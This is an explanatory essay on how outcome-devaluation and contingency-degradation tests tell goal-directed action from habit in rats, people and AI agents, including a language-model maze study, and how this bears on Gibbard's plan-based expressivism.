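# Goal-directed and habitual control as a test of whether artificial agents plan

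## The question, and the ideas it rests on

An animal, a person or a machine can do the same thing under either goal-directed or habitual control. A goal-directed action depends on the outcome the agent expects from it and on how much the agent values that outcome now. The situation in which the agent learned a habitual action triggers it, whatever the outcome's current value. Psychologists developed experiments on rats that distinguish the two kinds of control, and some researchers now run versions of them on artificial agents. The results also bear on moral philosophy, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard treats moral judgments as plans, which makes it matter whether an agent has plans.

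Adams and Dickinson (1981) illustrated the idea with a rat experiment at Cambridge, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and trained some rats to avoid the earned food and others to avoid the free food. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) explains that they did this by making the rats ill after they ate one type of pellet, until they refused to eat it. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced nothing. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the rats averse to the free food.

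Both groups had gone through the illness, and later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must come from what the lever used to produce. Pressing earned nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it now led to something nasty. (This is a test without feedback, which psychologists call a test in extinction. It prevents the agent from relearning the action's value during the test.) The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. More training can change the result. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found that mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less for a drink after having their fill of it, but mice with seven days did not.

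Suppose a program steers a figure around a small grid, and its designers give it a point whenever the figure fetches a token. After enough rounds, the figure heads straight for the token every time. The designers then decide that tokens are worth nothing, switch off the scoring and start one more round. The figure still heads straight for the token. Its behaviour resembles that of the mouse after seven days, but the mouse had drunk its fill before the test and the rat had been ill, whereas the program has received no information that the token's value has changed. It needs that information before its persistence can count as a habit, and providing it is a good part of the work of testing an artificial agent.

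A simulation in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* avoids the problem by changing the agent's goal directly. The agent learned to head for one exit, and then its goal was switched to the other. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed their behaviour at once, while those trained for longer, up to 320,000 steps, were more habitual. These agents were designed to combine habits and goals, so the result is not evidence that an ordinary trained program would do the same.

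If the rat or the program stops acting when the reward loses its value, that is the obvious candidate for evidence that it was acting on a plan. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains will leave it at home once she learns that the sky has cleared, because her plan leads to action only together with her beliefs about the facts. The rat that stops pressing the lever looks a bit like this, but it is hard to say how far the likeness goes.

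### Actions, outcomes and habits

An *action* is anything an agent does that can have an effect, from pressing a lever to typing a command into a computer. Its *outcome* is the event it brings about, such as the arrival of a pellet. Psychologists use *reward* for an outcome that the animal will work for, so the pellet is the reward. In machine learning, a reward is a number that the designers' software computes and feeds into the learning process. If a program gets a point for obtaining a token, the token is the outcome and the point is the reward. This difference matters for the tests. When a rat no longer wants pellets, their worth to the rat has changed, but the pellets themselves have not. For a program that has finished training and no longer receives reward numbers, it isn't obvious what an outcome's "worth to it" refers to.

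According to Perez and Dickinson, a goal-directed action rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome, whereas a habit needs neither. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, illustrate the difference with driving. A beginner plans each manoeuvre, while an experienced driver changes gear without attending to it, which works well until she has to drive on the other side of the road abroad. An onlooker usually can't tell which kind of control is at work, and often both are. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis on habit and alcoholism, places any given response on a continuum between the two. Experimenters therefore need to intervene and see how the agent responds.

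In *outcome devaluation*, the agent first learns an action that earns an outcome. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless and tests whether the action declines, as a goal-directed action does, or persists, as a habit does.

In *contingency degradation*, the outcome keeps its value, but the experimenter makes it equally likely with or without the action. A goal-directed action also declines in this test, because it no longer makes the outcome more likely, while a habit persists.

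Devaluation therefore targets the desire in Perez and Dickinson's pair, and degradation targets the belief. An agent can respond to one change and ignore the other. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of rats with hippocampal lesions that no longer responded to degradation but still responded to devaluation. A goal-directed agent can also look habitual in a devaluation test if the outcome hasn't really lost its value, because the agent still has reason to carry on. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns of this error in experiments on people. The token-fetching program is an extreme case of the same error.

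### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers often write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The rule may be explicit, like a table, or implicit in a trained network. Either way, two agents can have the same policy in every situation they have met so far but choose their actions by different processes, and then only their behavior in a new situation can distinguish them.

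Many reinforcement learners keep *stored values*, which are running estimates of how much reward an action tends to earn in a given situation. After each choice, the learner corrects the estimate using the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. This difference is usually called the reward prediction error (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). If the token always pays one point, the stored value of fetching it settles near one. If tokens then become worthless, the stored value stays near one until the agent has fetched some and got nothing for them.

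*Model-free control* means choosing actions by stored values learned from past reward, without predicting outcomes. *Model-based control* means predicting the outcome of each action and choosing by the value of those outcomes.

The terms "goal-directed" and "habitual" are best kept apart from "model-based" and "model-free", because the first pair describes what an action depends on and the second names computations that might explain that dependence. There is some reason to equate habits with model-free control and goal-directed actions with model-based control. As Gillan and colleagues point out, a model-free learner draws only on reward it has already had, so it can't take into account that an outcome has lost its value. Their data support the link between goal-directed action and model-based control. Among 90 online participants, those who learned in a more model-based way were also better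 at giving up responses for a coin that no longer paid. But how strongly people's choices followed past reward alone, the mark of model-free learning, was unrelated to whether they gave up. That leaves room for a rival account in which habits grow stronger through repetition, which *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites against equating the two pairs.

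### Language-model agents

A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. Training sets these numbers, which are called *weights*. The model's *context* is the text it is currently given, including the instructions, the question and the conversation so far. Apart from some randomness in picking words, a reply depends only on the weights and the context, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts over several steps, through software tools or in a simulated environment, and receives the results as part of its context.

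Starting a new conversation clears a language model's context but doesn't change its weights. An experimenter who wants to make tokens worthless to the model can therefore either state in the context that they are worthless or train the model further, which changes its weights. These two methods may not have the same effect. Language models also pose a difficulty that rats don't, because they have learned from text that describes how people with habits behave. Schulz and Scheuber, who propose a devaluation test for these agents, caution that a model could produce the pattern of a habit by extrapolating from such descriptions.

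A real agent has done something similar to fetching the worthless token. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, presented as text, to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. An agent with no preference between the routes would be expected to collect it about half the time.

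The agent's attraction to keys is probably not a habit in the sense needed here. The researchers never trained this agent to fetch keys and then took away their value. They explained the key's symbol in the instructions, and a reader might reasonably guess that the key was there for a reason. The attraction could also come from stories and games in the training text where keys matter. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door, so the detours rarely did much harm. The experiment is good evidence that useless objects can attract a language-model agent, but weak evidence about what kind of control produces the attraction.

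### Why it matters whether an agent has plans

*Expressivism* is the view that people who make moral judgments are expressing a practical state of mind, one more like disapproval or intention than like a belief about how things are (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*). On this view, someone who calls lying wrong is expressing such a state, whereas on the ordinary view she is describing lying, truly or falsely. Gibbard (2003), in *Thinking How to Live*, takes the state of mind to be a plan. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, gives the example of a man who says that he ought to take a drink now because his throat is dry, and so expresses his decision to take one. Someone else who says that the man ought to drink expresses a plan for what to do if in his situation. If Gibbard is right, only something that can be in a planning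 state, a state of mind that settles what to do in a situation, can make a moral judgment. A language model will readily produce the sentence "You ought to keep your promise", but on his view the sentence expresses a moral judgment of the model's own only if the model has a plan for it to express.

Gibbard (2007) distinguishes planning from habit in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*. He says that most organisms can't be interpreted, in any full sense, as addressing the question of what to do. Dogs chase squirrels and bark at intruders, and much of the time people too "just act out of habit or emotion".

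Gibbard's remark is hard to reconcile with the result from the rats in Cambridge, which passed the test that is supposed to rule out habit. Yet the plans that interest Gibbard include plans for situations the planner will never be in, such as being Socrates in his cell and choosing between escape and the hemlock, and it would be odd to credit a rat with such plans. So either passing the test shows something less than planning, or rats are capable of more than Gibbard's remark allows.

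Some of the difficulty comes from the word "plan", which has more than one meaning. Reinforcement learning researchers who call an agent a planner usually mean that it is model-based, so it works out where its actions lead and picks the best, as a chess program does. Gibbard's planning state is a state that settles what to do in a situation, whether actual, expected or imagined. A chess program might search through millions of positions without being in such a state. It would also be a mistake to conclude from one habitual lapse that a person has no plans, since she can hold a plan firmly and still reach for the light switch during a power cut.

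Anyone who runs these tests on an artificial agent, or judges a claim based on them, therefore faces two questions. How can an experimenter change what an outcome is worth to the agent, or what its action achieves, and be sure that the agent has registered the change and that nothing else explains its response? And if the agent then stops or continues the action, what does that show about whether it has plans in Gibbard's sense?

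## What Gibbard requires of a plan

To find out whether an agent has plans in Gibbard's sense, an experimenter needs to know how a plan would affect what the agent does. The definition of a plan as "a state of mind that settles what to do" is too loose for that. *Thinking How to Live* gives a more exact account, in which a plan combines with factual beliefs much as two premises combine in an argument.

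### The situations that plans cover

For Gibbard, someone can plan for situations she knows she will never be in, like that of Socrates in his cell. Gibbard also imagines Sherlock Holmes wondering what his landlady, Mrs Hudson, should do on a night when the two can't communicate. He still counts this as a kind of planning, because Holmes is working out what to do if in her plight (passage quoted in Ayars, 2022, *Deciding for Others*).

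Mrs Hudson's plight includes everything about her, so Holmes is planning for the case of being her, not for the case of being himself in her kitchen. Gibbard put the point more carefully in a 2006 reply, quoted in Yalcin's *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022). He said that to believe a person ought to do something is to require it of oneself for the hypothetical case of being, from this moment, in exactly that person's situation.

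Gibbard's "what to do" includes what to believe. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) considers the claim that we have good grounds to believe in natural selection but that Hume, with the evidence of his day, did not. Someone who makes this claim expresses a plan to believe in natural selection if she has our evidence, but not if she has Hume's.

Gibbard explains planning for being somebody else as "rehearsal for life". Ayars is not fully convinced, since people also have opinions about what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel should do, and forming these opinions is poor practice for anything they will face. But she doesn't think the objection is decisive, because people may have come to find such planning fascinating in itself, as Gibbard also suggests.

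### States of mind that rule one another out

Two plans conflict when they call for different actions in the same situation, just as two beliefs conflict when they settle a factual question differently. A plan that leaves something open doesn't conflict with one that settles it. MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* gives the example of planning to go to Berlin without having decided between the train and the bus. If the traveller later chooses the bus, she adds to her plan, which Gibbard doesn't count as changing her mind. She would be changing her mind if she decided to stay at home.

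Gibbard treats this kind of conflict as basic. Philosophers usually explain why "grass is green" and "grass isn't green" conflict by saying that they can't both be true, but Gibbard starts from disagreement. For him, accepting that grass isn't green means disagreeing with the belief that it is, and rejecting a plan means disagreeing with having it. He can therefore treat plans and beliefs alike without first showing that plans are true or false. He admits that he can't explain disagreement any further, but says that his opponents leave truth unexplained: "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others." Yalcin finds this a little glib, because philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker have worked hard on what gives a state of mind its content.

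A person whose plans leave nothing open has a *hyperplan*, which "covers any occasion for choice one might conceivably be in" and either permits or forbids each option there. If she also has a belief about every question of fact, she is in a *hyperstate*. Nobody is ever in one, but an ordinary person could reach many different hyperstates by filling in what she has left open. On Gibbard's definition, she is *committed* to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. If the traveller plans to go to Berlin by train or bus and then learns that no buses are running, she is committed to taking the train, because she would take it however she filled in the rest of her plans and beliefs.

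The idea resembles one in logic, where a conclusion follows from some premises if it belongs to every complete and consistent set of sentences that contains them. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, thinks the resemblance is misleading. For example, he believes he has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman. If he forms one without giving up any belief, he will have an opinion and also believe that he has none. So if a hyperstate has to be one that a functioning agent could be in, nobody can reach one just by adding opinions. If any consistent addition will do, the definition still works, but it allows hyperstates so strange that Gibbard can no longer use it for his more ambitious conclusions, such as that everyone is committed to there being some factual property that all permissible acts share.

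Morton also observes that we make many of our plans because we are limited. A plan to look out of the window before leaving the house is useful only to someone who doesn't already know the weather. An experimenter should count such checking as carrying out a plan, although a person in a hyperstate would have no use for it. Morton's other difficulty doesn't affect the example that follows, because that example involves no beliefs about the agent's own beliefs.

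### The umbrella example

Suppose the only fact that matters is whether it is raining or dry, and the only options are to take an umbrella or leave it. Suppose too that every hyperplan permits exactly one option in each kind of weather. There are then four hyperplans, because each must cover both rain and dry weather, with two possible options for each. Each hyperplan can be paired with either kind of weather, which makes eight *fact-plan pairs*. Each cell in the table is one pair, and the word in it is the thing to do.

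| Hyperplan | It is raining | It is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take |
| Take it only in rain | take | leave |
| Take it only when dry | leave | take |
| Never take it | leave | leave |

Someone with no view about the weather or about umbrellas leaves all eight cells open. If she comes to believe that it is raining, she rules out the "dry" column and four cells remain. If instead she plans to take the umbrella in rain, she rules out the bottom two rows, and four cells also remain. With both the belief and the plan, she has only the top two cells in the "raining" column. Both contain "take", so she is committed to taking the umbrella, even though she hasn't decided what to do in dry weather. Neither state alone would commit her, because two of her four cells would contain "leave" if she had only the belief, and one would if she had only the plan.

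She can also reason in reverse and infer a fact about the weather from her plan and a verdict about what to do. Suppose she has the same plan but is in a room without windows. A friend who knows the weather tells her that leaving the umbrella is the thing to do, and she accepts this. She now rules out every cell that contains "take". The only cell left in the top two rows is in the "dry" column, so she can conclude that it isn't raining.

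Some states of mind combine fact and plan in a way that can't be separated. MacFarlane's example is "Either Moriarty is not near or I ought to pack now", and the equivalent here is "Either it is dry or I ought to take the umbrella." Someone who accepts this rules out only the two cells where it is raining and the thing to do is leave the umbrella. The remaining six cells still include both kinds of weather and all four hyperplans. If we listed the facts she leaves open separately from the plans she leaves open, both lists would include every possibility, and neither would reflect what she had accepted. MacFarlane raises this objection to Yalcin's earlier proposal to model conversations with two separate lists, and concludes that the model needs to pair facts with plans.

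The either-or sentence is weaker than the plan. A person who is sure that it is dry can accept the sentence for that reason alone, even if she would go without an umbrella in rain. If she then found that it was raining, she would give up the sentence and leave the umbrella at home. Someone who plans to take the umbrella in rain has already decided what to do if it rains, even while she is sure that it is dry.

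The example simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes that a hyperplan always picks one option, but Yalcin (2016) points out in *Expressivism by force* that a hyperplan may permit both. Allowing ties gives three possibilities for each kind of weather, which makes nine hyperplans and eighteen pairs. Believing that it is raining leaves nine pairs, planning to take the umbrella in rain leaves six, and the two together leave three, all of which require her to take it. Second, the example has no entry for being unsure about the weather. MacFarlane notes that Gibbard's hyperplans sort situations by how they appear to the planner, so a fuller version would include a situation in which she can't tell whether it is raining.

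### Five requirements

The table shows how beliefs and plans combine, but not what makes it true that an agent has ruled out some cells and not others. Yalcin tries to explain this by how the agent's states lead to action. On his account, agents tend to act in ways that would conform to their plans if their factual beliefs were true. When their plans leave several options open, they choose the one they prefer, and when they have no plan for a situation, they rely on beliefs and desires alone. Together with the table, this account gives five requirements that an experimenter can check. The list is an interpretation of Gibbard, who does not give one himself.

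1. *The agent's action changes when its beliefs about the facts change.* This holds only for facts on which the plan depends. A person who plans to carry an umbrella whatever the weather will carry it in sunshine, and that is no evidence that she lacks a plan. An experimenter therefore needs some independent idea of what the plan is before a failure to change counts against the agent.

2. *It changes however the agent acquired the belief.* Nothing in the "raining" column depends on whether she saw the rain, heard about it from a neighbour or inferred it from the wet coats in the hall. If she picks up the umbrella at the sound of drops on the window but not when a neighbour tells her that it is pouring, and she believes the neighbour, the sound is probably triggering the action.

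3. *The same belief serves other plans.* Suppose she also has washing on the line and must choose whether to bring it in. There are now sixteen hyperplans and thirty-two pairs, and believing that it is raining rules out half of them, as before. If she plans to take the umbrella in rain and to bring the washing in when it rains, the belief reduces the possibilities to four, and in each of them she is to do both. Someone who hears that it is raining and picks up the umbrella, but leaves the washing out despite her plan, may have learned only a cue for umbrellas.

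4. *The agent has plans for situations it has not yet met, and carries them out once it believes it is in one.* A person who has lived all her life in a desert can plan to take an umbrella in rain. Acting sensibly when the rain comes isn't enough to show that she had the plan, because on Yalcin's account an agent without a plan can still act on its beliefs and desires. Some sign of the plan has to come earlier, such as her answer when someone asked what to do if it rained. For situations that nobody could make the agent believe it was in, there will be no conduct to observe.

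5. *The agent can negate and disjoin its plans and use them in inference, including inference back to the facts.* The windowless room is a case of inference back to the facts, and the either-or sentence is a disjunction. Negation is easy to get wrong, because three different states can look alike. A person may be undecided about taking the umbrella in rain. She may have rejected the plan to take it, in which case she permits herself to leave it but may be equally happy to take it. Or she may plan to leave it, and so rule out taking it. All three might leave the house without an umbrella, but they would reason differently about it.

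Inference matters so much to Gibbard because of an objection to expressivism that Peter Geach pressed in 1960. If calling lying wrong only expresses disapproval of lying, it is hard to see what "lying is wrong" contributes to "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong", which a person can say without disapproving of anything. Gibbard replies with fact-plan pairs, which give simple and complex sentences the same kind of content and so explain how one can follow from another. An agent that met the other four requirements but couldn't reason with its plans would lack something Gibbard needs to explain moral judgments as plans.

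### Could the combining happen blindly?

Philip Pettit, in *On Thinking How to Live: A Cognitivist View* (2006), objects that a belief and a plan could combine to produce an action without the agent representing that they do. A person's belief that it is raining and her plan to take the umbrella in rain might cause her to pick it up without her thinking that one bears on the other. Pettit takes this to favour *cognitivism*, the view that judgments about what to do are beliefs, which can be true or false. On his view, someone who thinks about what to do, rather than merely being moved to do it, has a belief about what is to be done.

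The woman in the windowless room uses her plan to find out about the weather, which a mechanism that only turned beliefs and plans into movements couldn't do. This gives Gibbard part of an answer. But a simple program could store the eight cells and cross them out in either direction, and few people would say that it understood what it was doing. So Pettit has a good case against treating the five requirements as sufficient for thinking about what to do. His case for cognitivism seems weaker, because beliefs can combine blindly too. Someone who believes that it is raining and that rain makes the steps slippery may slow down on the steps without thinking about how the two beliefs are connected. If both beliefs and plans can combine blindly, that blindness can't by itself show that judgments about what to do are beliefs.

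One can also accept the fact-plan pairs but deny that moral judgment is planning. Yalcin describes a view on which a judgment about what someone ought to do has the same structure as a plan but isn't a decision about how one will act. If that view is right, an agent could meet the five requirements for its own plans and still make no moral judgments.

### Planning for other people or deciding for them

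Gibbard's account is least natural when the judgment is about someone else. If I think Mary should leave her marriage, then on his view I plan to leave if I am Mary in her exact situation. Ayars argues that I have instead decided that Mary is to leave, and she raises three objections to Gibbard's account.

Ayars objects that Gibbard's account doesn't capture disagreement. If I think Mary must leave and you think she needn't, we disagree. But according to Gibbard, my plan is about what I am to do in her place, and yours is about what you are to do there. Ayars compares this to my saying "I'm happy" and your saying "I'm not", which is not a disagreement. She also objects that Gibbard makes the judgment partly about me, when it should be about Mary alone. Believing that Zoe is nervous differs in a similar way from believing that I would be nervous if I were Zoe.

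Finally, Ayars thinks that Gibbard treats two judgments as one, and she illustrates this with an egomaniac who holds that everyone, in every situation, should do what is best for him. The egomaniac accepts that if he is Mary, he should do what is best for Mary. But he knows that he isn't Mary, so he denies that Mary should do what is best for herself. Ayars concedes that this case doesn't settle the matter, since judgments that seem distinct sometimes turn out to be the same.

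Ayars says that we often decide for other people, though this sounds impossible. Someone who doesn't know the menu asks her friend to choose for her, and the friend says, "You should get the burrito." The friend's decision succeeds if it leads the other person to order the burrito. This explains why someone can think that a stranger should leave her marriage without feeling any urge to help her do it, since a decision for another person is meant to move that person, not the one who makes it. Decisions for others also have to be consistent with one's own. If only one burrito is left, the friend can't consistently decide that the other person is to have it and then order it herself. Ayars distinguishes decisions from intentions, partly to answer a problem that Michael Bratman raised for Gibbard. Someone who picks one of several identical dresses intends to wear that one but doesn't think that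 she should wear it rather than the others.

In *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, Shea argues that this demand for fit is too strict. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt this weekend, when she can have only one visitor, but his sister Ann knows that he has booked a holiday and won't visit. It is natural to think that Bob should visit and that, since he won't, Ann should. Ayars treats these judgements as two decisions, which are incoherent because they can't both be carried out. Gibbard's view allows both judgements because it treats them as plans for two different situations, being Bob and being Ann.

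Another of Shea's cases is a problem for both accounts. Claire should drive to the hospital to see her sick uncle, but whenever she tries, she ends up at the spa next door. She could stay at home and telephone him instead, but she can't do both. Many people would say that she should visit, and also that she should stay at home and call, since she won't visit. If each judgment is a plan for Claire's situation, the two plans conflict. Gibbard and Ayars could insist that she should visit and not stay at home, because visiting is part of the best course open to her, whatever she will actually do. But that is a disputed moral claim, and an account of what moral judgments are shouldn't have to assume it.

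Ayars's view of judgments about oneself is close to Gibbard's, so the five requirements apply on either account when an experimenter tests an agent's plans for its own conduct. The two accounts differ on judgments about others. If an agent says that a person in some situation ought to keep a promise, Gibbard's account predicts that the agent would keep it if it believed itself to be in exactly that situation. On Ayars's account, the first evidence of the judgment is the advice the agent gives and whether that advice fits with the agent's other decisions. Shea's cases show why experimenters should be careful when scoring that fit. An agent that recommends two incompatible actions may be reasoning well if it recommends the second because it expects the first not to happen.

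## How devaluation and degradation tests are run on animals and people

Experiments on animals test a narrow version of Gibbard's first requirement, that an agent's actions change when its beliefs about the facts change. A rat can't say whether it has noticed a change in an outcome's value or in what its action achieves, so each step of the two tests is meant to rule out another reason the action might stop or continue.

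### Making an outcome worthless

A devaluation test has five steps.

1. *Train the action.* The animal learns to earn an outcome, for example by pressing a lever for food. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, describe a typical design in which it learns two actions that earn two different foods. Experimenters usually reward only some of the presses. A rat that had earned food with every press would soon notice in step 3 that the lever no longer worked, and would stop before it had shown much.

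2. *Devalue the outcome away from the action.* With the lever out of reach, the experimenter lets the animal eat one food until it wants no more, or makes it ill after eating with an injection of lithium chloride. If the illness followed pressing, the rat might stop because pressing itself had become unpleasant, which wouldn't show that it knew what pressing used to earn.

3. *Test without feedback.* The lever comes back but delivers nothing, so the rat can't relearn the value of pressing.

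4. *Compare with an outcome left valuable.* Pressing declines anyway once it earns nothing, and a rat that has just eaten or been ill may be sluggish. The experimenter therefore looks for a larger decline in the action that earned the devalued food. Adams and Dickinson compared two groups of rats. With two actions and two foods, the experimenter can make the comparison within each animal.

5. *Check that the outcome lost its value.* After the test, the experimenter offers the food again. If the rat eats it eagerly, its pressing is no evidence of habit.

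Experiments on people follow the same steps but can devalue outcomes in more ways. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) mentions studies in which researchers let participants eat their fill of a snack, disconnected the electrodes that had been shocking them, or told them that a currency was now worthless. Telling people is quick but works only if they understand and believe it, so the check in step 5 has to cover that too.

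The length of the test can affect the result. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that the gap between the rates of the two actions is often widest at the start. As the animal presses both levers less, the rates converge and a statistical test is less likely to detect a difference. An experimenter might therefore classify an action as goal-directed from the first few minutes but as habitual from the whole session. The opposite error is also possible. Dezfouli and colleagues found that habitual pressing could become goal-directed again during a long test without feedback, perhaps because the rats broke up a well-practised sequence of movements into separate actions. Plotting both rates over time shows which of these happened.

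### Learning what the outcome is worth now

Changing an animal's needs doesn't always change what it will work for. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar solution with one action and dry food pellets with another, then made them thirsty and tested them without giving them either reward. Only rats that had already consumed both while thirsty favoured the action that had earned the sugar solution.

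An animal has to learn by experience what an outcome is worth in a new state, such as hunger. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. In 1992, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later tested them hungry, they pressed faster only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

An experimenter who didn't know about incentive learning would see no change in the thirsty rats and might conclude that they were acting from habit. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, use the example to warn against this mistake. The standard methods of devaluation reduce the risk, because a rat that eats its fill of a food, or eats it repeatedly and falls ill, experiences the food as it becomes less attractive.

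An experiment with salt seems to show that experience isn't always necessary. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used rats that had never lacked salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon kept away from the lever. The researchers then injected them with drugs that cause a strong craving for salt. When the lever next appeared, without any salty water, the rats rushed to it and gnawed it, even though they had never tasted salt while craving it.

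Two differences help to reconcile the results. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever signalled salt, but nothing the rats did to the lever made salt arrive. The salt also followed the signal immediately, whereas Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to press or pull, walk over to the food or drink and push open a flap.

Balleine's experiment suggests that distance from the outcome matters. Rats that had trained hungry and were tested full still pressed the lever a lot, but they seldom went through the flap to where the food would be. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, when he ate watermelon and later that day was sick from too much wine. The next morning he set off thirsty to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

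An action can seem insensitive to an outcome's value when the animal hasn't connected its new state with that outcome. An animal's response to a nearby signal also may not predict how it would treat an action several steps away from the reward. The salt experiment is impressive evidence that rats can revalue an outcome without tasting it again, but it doesn't show that they would have pressed a lever to get it.

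### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The *contingency* between an action and an outcome is the difference that the action makes to the outcome's probability:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Contingency is the probability of the outcome when the agent acts minus its probability when the agent doesn't. Suppose an experimenter divides a session into 100 one-second periods and the rat presses in 50 of them. Forty of the presses bring a pellet, and no pellets arrive in the other 50 seconds, so the contingency is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets in the seconds without a press.

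| Free pellets in the 50 seconds without a press | Probability of a pellet with a press | Probability without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Pressing earns the rat the same reward in every row. Only the number of free pellets changes, and once it reaches 40, the rat gains nothing by pressing. The procedure has four steps.

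1. *Train the action with a positive contingency.* The animal first has to learn that acting makes the outcome more likely.

2. *Add free outcomes when the animal isn't acting, and leave the payment for acting alone.* If acting paid less than before, a decline might be the ordinary result of earning less.

3. *Compare with an action that earns a different outcome.* Free food fills an animal up and keeps it busy eating, so it may press less even if it hasn't noticed the contingency.

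4. *Test both actions later without feedback.* By then any temporary fullness has worn off, and no new outcomes can affect the choice.

The second step was hard to carry out before *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior* (Hammond, 1980) introduced a way to fix the probabilities second by second. Until then, changes in an animal's pressing rate could alter the contingency the experimenter was trying to control. Hammond trained 57 rats to press for water with a strongly positive contingency, then moved them to a weaker, zero or negative one. They pressed less as the contingency fell. At zero contingency, each press was as likely to bring water as before, so Hammond could rule out that the rats pressed less because pressing no longer produced water.

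A more recent experiment, *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, added the comparison in step 3. Rats learned to earn grain pellets with one action and chocolate pellets with another. During degradation, the first press in any second had a 1 in 20 chance of earning its pellet. In each second without a press, the rats had the same chance of getting a free pellet, but only of one kind. The contingency was therefore zero for the action that earned that kind and stayed at 0.05 for the other. *Controlling one's world*, a study of primates, used two juices in the same way, so the animals got free juice in both conditions.

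### How a habit can pass the degradation test

The animal receives outcomes throughout step 2, so a model-free learner could reduce its pressing without ever predicting what pressing will bring. The devaluation test avoids this problem. Such a learner might store one value for pressing and another for doing nothing. If each pellet is worth one point, the value of pressing in the example settles near 0.8, while the value of doing nothing starts near zero and rises towards 0.8 as free pellets arrive. The difference between the two values is the contingency, and as it shrinks, the learner presses less. Hammond's result counts against a learner that stores only the value of pressing, since that value never changed, but a learner that stores both values would behave much as the rats did.

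Testing later without feedback doesn't rule out relearning, because it may already have happened. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, for example, rats had a short test without rewards, three days of degradation with free rewards between trials, and then another short test. The final test shows how the rats chose without rewards, but their stored values could have changed during the three days of degradation.

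Degradation tests work better with two different foods. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action and doesn't record which food it got. If it values grain and chocolate equally, free chocolate raises the value of doing nothing as much as free grain would, so it should press less for grain in both cases. An animal that stops pressing for grain only when grain is free must be using some information about which food is which. However, the comparison needs an agent that wants some of each food. An agent that only wanted as many pellets as possible would have no reason to press in either case, however well it understood the contingencies.

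The experimenter could also tell people the new contingency and then test them without feedback. Rats can't be told, but the experimenter could give them the free food while the lever is out of reach. However, they might not conclude that free food will also come when the lever is there.

Another difficulty arises when acting has no downside. Molinero and colleagues point out that if the contingency falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the best policy is still to press all the time. At zero, pressing makes no difference, so someone who presses out of boredom loses nothing. They therefore lowered the contingency to −0.3 in their experiments, so that a reward arrived in 60% of the seconds in which participants pressed and 90% of those in which they didn't.

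They make this objection to *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi and colleagues, 2019). In that study, people could press a space bar for 25p rewards during twelve two-minute blocks. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder judged the contingencies as well as other participants, but pressed more than them when the contingency was weak. Most of the extra pressing came while the contingency was still positive, when pressing was a sensible way to earn money.

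The two tests also make different demands, so they sometimes disagree. Rats with hippocampal damage that respond to devaluation but not to degradation may still know what the lever used to earn but be unable to learn that the food now comes without pressing it. The model-free learner with two stored values would show the opposite pattern. It would stop pressing in a degradation test after enough experience of free rewards, but keep pressing in a devaluation test without feedback. An experimenter can therefore learn more from a disagreement between the tests than from either result alone.

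### When acting cancels the reward

In an *omission schedule*, the animal gets the reward only if it withholds the action. If it always gets the reward when it does so, the contingency is −1.

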